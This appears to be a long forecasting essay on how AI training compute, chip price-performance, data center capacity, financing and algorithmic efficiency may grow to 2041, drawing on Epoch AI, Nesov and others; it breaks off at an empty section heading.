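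The remaining room to improve chips' energy efficiency depends on the number format. Measured against the limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, Nvidia's B200 could become about 145 times more efficient at 16 bits and about 500 times more efficient at 4 bits. The room is larger at 4 bits because they assumed that halving the number of bits cuts the energy per operation to a quarter, while on real chips it cuts it only to about half.

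Since 2000, energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the limit of 207 times the H100's efficiency in about 2043. If they improved by 55% a year, as Nvidia's best chips have, they would reach it in about 2034. So the energy limit probably won't stop conventional chips from improving before 2041, but it makes another fifteen years at Nvidia's pace very unlikely.

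### Other kinds of hardware

Ho and colleagues left out optical, analog, in-memory and reversible computing, any of which could in principle beat their limit. None has yet replaced digital transistors for AI. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for developing such hardware but notes that the practical energy savings depend on the workload.

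Optical hardware is closest to large-scale use in communication. Light can carry data over a distance without charging a long wire. Imec's roadmap puts optical links next to the processor from about 2030 but keeps transistors for arithmetic to 2041.

In-memory analog computing reduces the energy used to fetch data by doing multiplication inside the memory. Each weight of a neural network is stored as the conductance of a memory cell. When a voltage is applied, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. Lee estimates that the energy saved by moving computation closer to data depends on how much more energy it takes to move data than to compute. If moving data takes 100 times as much, and energy rises with the square of distance, the saving is tenfold. But analog currents are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers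 uses some of the energy saved.

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by never erasing information, and it recovers the energy stored in the circuit instead of turning it into heat. To recover that energy, it has to charge and discharge its circuits slowly. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, while the chip itself cost $30,000. At these prices, a chip that used no electricity but ran at half speed would make computing much more expensive.

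Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance but usually need cooling to about 4 kelvin. Landauer's minimum is 75 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would spend 74 joules to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the advantage exactly. Superconducting chips could still save energy because today's chips use far more than the minimum, but the saving must exceed the energy used by real refrigerators, which are much less efficient than perfect ones.

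Quantum computers aren't known to help with the multiplication that AI chips do. They can hold a combination of many states at once, but a measurement returns only one result. An algorithm is therefore useful only if it makes the wrong answers cancel out, and researchers know how to do that for only a few kinds of problem, such as factoring numbers and simulating molecules. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review concludes that quantum computing won't replace today's semiconductor technology even if it becomes mainstream.

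The review also notes that developing a chip can cost over $100 million and take two years. That makes it hard for an unproven design to catch up with one that improves every year. I expect at least one of these technologies to find a niche by 2041, but forecasters shouldn't count on them for a large general gain.

### Each doubling takes more research

Even if physics allows better chips, someone has to pay to develop them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many "effective" researchers as in the early 1970s, measured as research spending divided by researchers' wages. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that transistor density grew a steady 35% a year over this period, so each researcher contributed a shrinking amount to the growth rate.

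Some economists find this unsurprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that density has doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so another doubling now adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. By that measure, researchers have become vastly more productive. Both descriptions are correct, but for exponential growth to continue, the next doubling has to arrive on time, and that requires a growing number of researchers.

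A second objection is that much chip research is not aimed at increasing density. Clancy replies that this could explain the whole result only if the share of research effort devoted to density had fallen from 100% to about 5%.

A simple model shows what would happen if research budgets stopped growing. Suppose that

growth rate of density = a · R / Dᵇ

where R is the number of researchers, D is density, and a and b are constants. An 18-fold rise in R over about 44 years, with growth steady at 35%, implies that b is about 0.22. To maintain that growth until 2041, the industry would need about 2.7 times as many researchers as today. If the number stayed flat, growth would fall gradually from 35% to 16% a year, and density would rise 23-fold in fifteen years instead of 90-fold. Progress would slow a lot, but it wouldn't stop.

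The model doesn't include physical limits, and imec's planned 10% a year is well below the model's starting point. The model still matters for AI because chip sales pay for chip research. The current boom is probably raising research budgets, and since new manufacturing methods take many years to develop, some of the benefit should arrive in the 2030s. If AI spending then levels off, research budgets probably will too, unless sales of other electronics make up the difference or AI takes over part of the research.

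### The record of failed predictions

Predictions that chips are about to stop improving have often been wrong. In the early 2000s the industry warned in its own roadmap that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel, and leakage fell by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage was below 2% of power. They also cite a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could never exceed about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. El Capitan, a supercomputer that uses newer technology, now reaches 59 billion.

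But Dennard scaling did end, and optimists have missed their dates too, including by eight years for CFETs. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that the time between nodes is increasing, and that the industry gave up its shared roadmap about ten years ago because it had become too hard. This record gives good reason to expect engineers to keep finding improvements, but much less reason to expect the old pace.

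### Fifteen years of price-performance

Two sources of improvement are fairly easy to estimate. If density keeps growing at the pace of imec's roadmap, it will rise about 4.4-fold by 2041. If competition cuts Nvidia's prices until buyers get as much performance per dollar as Google gets from its own chips, that adds another factor of 2.5. Together, these would raise performance per dollar about 11-fold, provided the denser chips cost no more per unit of area. The third column shows how much improvement would have to come from other sources, including better designs, stacking, cheaper manufacturing and new kinds of hardware.

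| Growth per year | After fifteen years | Needed from everything else | Where the rate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 15x | 1.4x | imec's density plan plus lower margins |
| 1.33x | 72x | 7x | Epoch AI's estimate for GPUs, 2006–2021 |
| 1.4x | 156x | 14x | Nvidia's data center chips, 2007–2025 |
| 1.49x | 400x | 36x | Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips sold, 2023–2025 |

The first row is based on engineering plans, while the others extend past trends that the people who measured them did not necessarily expect to last until 2041. The forecasters Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years, or 1.36x a year.

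The 1.49x rate looks too high. It would need gains of 27% a year from everything else, about the rate Nvidia achieved between 2016 and 2025 by using its transistors better, and much of that improvement can't be repeated. The 1.4x rate needs 19% a year, which is hard but possible if stacking becomes cheap or a new kind of hardware succeeds. If neither happens, a rate between 1.2x and 1.33x seems more likely.

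Electricity also limits the gains if hardware prices fall faster than energy efficiency improves. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about 10% as much as the chip. If hardware became 400 times cheaper per operation while energy efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, electricity would make up almost half of the combined cost, and buyers would get only about 240 times as much computing for their money.

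## Can the total computing power built for AI keep multiplying to 2030 and after?

By 2041, better chips will probably multiply the computing a dollar buys by 15 to 150. Any growth beyond that has to come from building more chips, and more data centers to run them. Capacity can probably keep growing about 2x a year or more until 2030, since companies have already planned and financed much of that growth. After that, growth of 1.3x to 1.6x a year is more likely, unless AI earns so much that the whole economy starts growing far faster.

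### How fast capacity is growing

The 5x yearly growth in training compute is measured across the five largest models at any given time. Epoch AI finds that their training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The latest part of this trend is uncertain because developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025.

Total capacity is growing more slowly. Since 2024, the AI chips sold each quarter have supplied about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. In 2023 the figure was about 6 times, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after ChatGPT's release.

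Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of about 1.5 million. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record capacity of a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. The longer trend is slower, with the performance of leading systems doubling every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year.

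The next few records will probably come more slowly too. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would mean growth of about 2.2x a year from Colossus 2's current size. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could hold the record in early 2028 should already be under construction. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, built from satellite images and permits, covers only 44% of the world's AI computing, so it could have missed a larger site.

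### Taking a larger share

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world total, so their share has risen. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also became more efficient, so its computing power grew about 4x a year, to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025.

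In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates how much room the leading labs have to increase their share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the working chips at the end of 2025. With xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was still less than half. The rest ran other companies' models, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

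Suppose that two companies start with 20% of the total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. After n years their share is

20% × (4/3)ⁿ

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If Google and Meta expand just as fast, the room runs out sooner. From then on, the leaders can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up 4x a year would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI infrastructure every year, even with better chips. Josh You does not expect progress to hit a wall at that point, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

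A single training run has more room to grow than a company does, because the largest runs in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Training compute grows 5x a year. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.5, so the computing power of the chips used grows about 3.3x. If total capacity grows 2.5x a year, the largest run's share rises by about a third each year, to roughly 4% in 2027.

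Runs are also likely to stop getting longer at about that time. The full 5x would then have to come from chips, and the share would have to double every year, to 17% in 2029 and 34% in 2030. A company that owned 30% of the world's AI chips and put half of them into one run would reach only 15%. Growth of 5x a year is therefore unlikely to last beyond about 2029 unless total production speeds up.

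### Electric power and construction

The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 100 megawatts, and their power needs had been growing 2.1x a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would need about 4 gigawatts starting from 100 megawatts, or 12 gigawatts starting from the 300 megawatts that Colossus 1 needed. Epoch AI projects about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power plants generate.

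So far, builders have kept up. According to Epoch AI's overview, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to one gigawatt, so at that pace a single site would reach 10 gigawatts in 2029. Developers could also split a training run between several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, or generate their own electricity from gas or solar panels with batteries.

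The total amount of electricity is less of a problem before 2030 than finding sites with a large grid connection, permits and builders ready to start. *AI in 2030* calculates that if AI's consumption doubled every year from 2023, it would reach 640 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 2.4% of the world's demand. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is leasing 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for the company at five sites from different developers, so all five can be built at once.

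xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, although a data center of that size typically takes one to two years. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft has already cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Chips, memory and communication

An AI chip needs three scarce things: a processor made on an advanced node, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which mounts the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production.

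AI companies can still get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but they have hardly anyone left to outbid for packaging and memory, so growth there has to come from new factories. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce's projection that the packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, and argues that memory has become the main limit. Memory's share of AI chip component costs fits that view, having risen from 52% to 63% in the two years to early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

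Supply can still jump when a bottleneck eases. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so by Epoch AI's estimate the shipments' total computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Processors may become the bottleneck near the end of the decade. If AI's use of advanced processor production grew 1.65x a year, it would go from 12% of 2025's output to all of it in a little over four years. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. But a new factory takes four to five years, so any that will help in 2030 must already be in planning.

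Communication delays set a different kind of limit, because adding chips cannot remove them. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and adjust the model's weights before the next step begins. Data must pass through the model's layers in order, so each step takes a minimum amount of time however many chips share the work. If that minimum were two seconds, a nine-month run could have at most 12 million steps. Developers can use more data in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra data improves the model very little.

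*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined this delay along with power, chip manufacturing and training data. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022.

### Who pays for it

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies, often called hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (lasting assets such as chips and buildings) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. That was 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Not all of this spending is for AI, but other companies also build AI data centers. Josh You estimates that total AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost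 1% of the world economy.

Hyperscalers can no longer pay for this growth out of their own earnings. The Decoder cites an Epoch AI analysis showing that capital expenditure at the five largest is growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations is growing 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares.

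Sources disagree on whether lenders will cover the difference. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. It also cites a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and that meeting it would take almost $7 trillion. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical gigawatt lower, at $38 billion.

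Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that a lack of money is unlikely to limit AI computing soon. Its example is Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building program when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent almost $50 billion for the program, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers.

The chip loan shows how much of the risk lenders will accept. A separate company borrows the money, buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the loan. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of the loan has no such protection and pays 8.5%.

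So investors were willing to rely on Anthropic alone for only a small part of the total. The rest depended on its suppliers, who profit when Anthropic expands. This works well while the market grows, but if demand for AI fell, the suppliers would lose sales just as they had to cover their customers' debts.

Revenue eventually has to pay for this computing power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. You and Bye note that growth may have slowed within 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, which raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

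Equipment that costs $1 trillion and lasts five years needs roughly $200 billion a year in revenue to cover its cost, before electricity, staff and interest. The whole generative AI market now earns almost that much. But if companies keep spending a little over $1 trillion a year, the yearly cost of their equipment will rise to more than $1 trillion by the early 2030s. Revenue could reach that level by about the end of 2030 even if its growth slowed to 50% a year. Revenue would have to grow much faster to justify further large increases in spending.

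Demand doesn't seem to be limiting the growth of AI computing power at the moment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text people want from AI models at current prices is growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing 3.4x a year. The demand figure is based on rough proxies, such as the amount of text that Google processes. But the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May 2026, which would be odd if companies had built too many.

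### The case for growth to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that training compute will keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030. At that rate, training the largest models of 2030 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, on chips and equipment costing about $200 billion.

One reason is that the trend has lasted since 2010, and extending it from 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. The companies' spending plans also fit the trend until at least 2028. Although power, chips and communication will all be difficult, Epoch AI finds none of them a clear obstacle before 2030 and sees investment as the largest uncertainty.

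Epoch AI also argues against the worry that running models (inference) will leave too little computing to train them. Past results suggest that training a model with ten times the computing can cut the inference computing needed for the same work about tenfold. If a company uses 100 units of computing for inference and 1 for training, it could get the same output with 10 units for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Companies therefore have a reason to use fairly similar amounts for training and inference.

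The forecast has held up well on revenue. It assumed that the leading companies' revenue would grow 3x a year, and their revenue has since grown faster than that.

Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is also easier than the growth rate suggests. Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the data center OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough in 2026 to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growing from that to 10²⁹ by 2030 takes a 25-fold increase, or 2.2x a year, which is slightly less than the growth in total chip sales.

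The number of chips looks achievable too. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 10²² operations in nine months, so a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need around 10 million H100-equivalents, which is seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the largest site keeps growing at the 2.2x a year that current plans imply, it will reach that size in mid-2029, in time to finish the run in 2030. Developers who wanted a shorter run could link several sites. So a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 is likely, but it would not show that the 5x trend had continued.

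### The case for delay

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 newsletter that growth will slow sooner because projects take longer as they get bigger. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data center takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in investment therefore adds about a year to the time between planning and product.

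This matters because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, and each round takes longer than the last. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the newsletter calculates that the delay would push this to about 2035. The size of the delay is a rough guess, and according to the newsletter the true effect could plausibly be half as large.

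Investors have not been that cautious so far. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before, and lenders financed Anthropic before its revenue took off. Some projects have also sped up. Meta's Hyperion, which the newsletter in 2025 expected in late 2029 or 2030, is now expected in January 2028.

But the longest delays in the argument come from building chip factories, which becomes necessary when a single company invests around $300 billion. Companies are only now getting close to that scale, with Amazon planning to spend $220 billion in 2026. Long lead times are therefore a better argument for a slowdown after 2028 than before it.

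### After 2030

Training costs can't keep growing 3.5x a year until 2041, because at that rate they would rise from $1 billion per training run today to more than a thousand times the world's annual output.

Slower growth would reach the same limit a little later. At 70% a year, AI capital expenditure would go from $1 trillion to $100 trillion in under nine years. Power has a similar limit. If the largest training run used 10 gigawatts in 2030 and that figure kept growing 2.1x a year, by about 2038 the largest run would use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2030.

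Financial analysts expect spending to level off much earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then almost no growth until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been too low. The Next Web reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are also less reliable than those for next year, because analysts have few company plans to base them on.

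Capacity would keep growing for some time even if the consensus were right, because the current stock of AI chips is small compared with what $1.1 trillion a year can buy. If a dollar buys 1.4x as much computing each year as it did the year before, and few chips are retired, capacity would grow about tenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, or 1.8x a year.

Vladimir Nesov calculated what happens once spending stops rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, which together could do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The Abilene site was to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026, which meant computing power was growing 3.55x a year. Its cost of $22–28 billion implied that spending was growing 2.35x a year. Two more years at those rates would produce a $140 billion system in 2028, about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's. Continuing to 2030 would require a $770 billion system, which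 seemed out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

Without further growth in spending, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, for which Nesov takes 1.4x a year. The time needed for another 2,000-fold increase is then

log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

The six years of growth from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050 to repeat.

Nesov's prediction for the size of the 2026 system almost exactly matched Epoch AI's schedule, which had Abilene reaching one million H100-equivalents in November 2026. The 2028 system looks late, since the largest site planned for January 2028 has 3.7 million H100-equivalents and the system would need about 15 million. Nesov also thought sites of that size were more likely to arrive between 2029 and 2031, which would delay the slowdown by a year or two and make growth before it less steep.

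### How slow would the slowdown be?

One objection from readers of Nesov's post was that chips will get cheaper once Nvidia can no longer charge such high margins. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them entirely would make computing 2.5 times cheaper, which would save less than three of the 22 years. A fall in margins before 2030 would add to the growth before the slowdown, making the contrast with later growth even sharper.

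A stronger objection starts from supply. One commenter expects chip factories to keep expanding, so that the world makes 1.3x as much AI silicon each year and each square millimeter does 1.2x as much work. Together, that is

1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56x a year

At this rate, another 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years instead of 22.

Nesov reached almost the same rate by considering how rich the largest companies might become. The biggest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later a single company could spend about $80 billion a year. If the largest AI companies become three times as rich by 2050, spending on the biggest systems could grow about 1.1x a year, on top of the 1.4x a year from better chips. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s before that growth resumes.

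The $80 billion is already out of date, since Amazon plans to spend almost three times as much in 2026. That may mean 1.1x is too low, but spending during a boom is weak evidence of what companies can afford for decades. The opposite objection is that chip research will slow down if chip sales stop growing, which would make even 1.4x too optimistic.

The biggest open question is how much AI will earn. All these estimates assume an economy that grows at roughly its usual pace. If the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that within six years either revenue growth slows or AI transforms the economy, though they don't consider such growth a reasonable forecast. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which one sufficiently large training run can automate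 all work. In that model, the optimal investment in AI quickly rises to more than 10% of world output.

Rapid growth in computing could continue through the 2030s, but only if AI had already become able to do a large share of human work. A forecaster therefore can't use that growth to argue that AI will become that capable.

### Three paths to 2041

The table shows three paths, starting from Nesov's estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest training run possible in 2026. On the first, spending follows the analysts' consensus and stays flat after 2030, while price-performance improves 1.3x a year. On the second, training compute grows as fast as chip sales do now until 2030, then by 1.56x a year, the rate from the supply calculation. On the third, the leading companies keep increasing training compute 4x a year until 2030 by taking a larger share of total computing power, and AI's income then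 supports growth of 2x a year. None of the paths includes a war, strict regulation or a deliberate pause by developers.

The last column shows the yearly AI capital expenditure each path implies, assuming it is $1.2 trillion in 2030 and that, on the second and third paths, price-performance improves 1.4x a year.

| Path | Growth per year to 2030 | Growth per year, 2030–2041 | Training compute in 2041 (2026 = 1) | Largest run in 2041 | Yearly spending in 2041 |
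| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending levels off | 1.8x | 1.3x | 190 | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $1.2 trillion |
| Factories keep expanding | 2.5x | 1.56x | 5,200 | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | $4 trillion |
| AI enlarges the economy | 4x | 2x | 520,000 | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | $60 trillion |

The second path seems the most likely if AI does not transform the economy, because it needs only moderate growth in spending. The third would cost more than half of the world's current output every year, so it is possible only in a much larger economy. Even then, fifteen more years of growth at 5x a year would give almost 60,000 times as much computing power as the third path.

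On all three paths, more than 40% of the growth to 2041, measured in orders of magnitude, comes in the first four years. So if AGI depends mainly on training compute, the chance of reaching it in any one year is probably higher before about 2030 than after.

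## How fast are AI algorithms improving, and does that depend on computing power?

By most estimates, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability to a third or less of its previous level each year. Slower growth in computing after 2030 would matter less if algorithms kept improving this quickly, but their improvement would probably slow too, after a delay. Much of the measured gain appears only on large computers, and developers find new methods partly by running experiments on those computers.

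### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers compare an old training method with a new one by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same error. For a language model, the error (or loss) measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁴, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. "Algorithm" is a loose term here because most measurements also count better training data.

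Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition from 2012 to 2019 averages about 1.7x a year. Language models have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI analyzed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of error had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3x a year. Over about a decade, training became roughly 22,000 times as efficient.

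At 3x a year, matching one of today's models in three years would take

1 / (3 × 3 × 3) = 1/27

of the compute. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁵. If chips also gave 1.4x as much computing per dollar each year, a $1 billion training run would cost about $14 million.

That is what it takes to catch up, which is easier than moving ahead. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation doesn't help anyone build a model better than the best existing one.

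### The newest estimates

Newer studies mostly find faster progress, but they disagree widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, estimated how much of the growth came from larger training runs, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and compared models on it. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level of ability has fallen.

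| Source | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 2024 study of language models | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 2x–37x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 2x–50x |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10x | 2x–50x |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60x | |

Ho's best guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it includes post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The 2024 figure covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

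The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute, so a trend line may be based on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply a 5x gain every month, or 240 million times a year. Another problem is that the 2024 study assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have led it to overstate the growth rate as much as ninefold.

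Even so, several methods with different weaknesses all suggest that algorithms improve several-fold each year. A reasonable cautious estimate is 3x a year, and 10x is plausible once post-training is included.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

It's hard to see what could have made algorithms 10x more efficient every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. But both models are Transformers, the network design introduced in 2017, and the differences between them look fairly modest.

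Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from by removing improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Together with the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older network design, they reduced it by 7.9x, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x. Including published estimates for improvements that the team did not test, the total was about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

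The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. For each design it fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute C:

error − 1.9 = a · C^(−b)

where 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would make on this text. The exponent b was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers benefit more from extra compute. Setting the two errors equal shows that an LSTM needs more compute than a Transformer by a factor proportional to

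C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was between 8x and 29x, depending on the error chosen. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352x.

A second change that matters more at scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Scaling laws published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues implied that ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that both should grow about equally, by 3.2x each. The mistake made little difference to small models, but by 2023 correcting it was worth 3.7x. All other improvements contributed 2.6x, so the total was

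352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes supply 88% of this.

So algorithmic progress is partly a product of larger computers. If a developer used the same Transformer design every year on ever larger computers, its methods would seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they would show no improvement over the methods it used the year before.

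Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much difference this makes, using an earlier version of the same results. From 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training compute grew, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the gain at that fixed level would have come from a single invention, the Transformer.

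The exact numbers are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments about five orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain across that range, and their analysis may even understate how much of the gain depends on scale. They counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, as a fixed gain of 2x, while Forethought cites two studies in which that gain was much larger and grew with scale.

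The larger gap is that the study ends in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Reasoning models gave a gain of roughly 10x on some benchmarks. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Algorithms can therefore improve for a while without larger training runs, but they may still need large computers, because post-training by trial and error works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and small models often don't.

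### The part played by better data

Better training data probably explains much of the rest. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers gained most by replacing raw web text with carefully filtered and artificially generated text, though algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, better data gave a 12x gain over the whole period and better model designs gave 3.7x. Together they gave only 15x in six years, or 1.57x a year. This is well below the usual figure of 3x a year, as one would expect if many improvements help mainly at larger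 scales.

Gains from data might not last, however. Most of the public collections come from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed stock of text. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Patel and Han did not test artificial text, so their experiment doesn't show whether it could replace the web as a source of improvement.

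### Cheaper training and cheaper use

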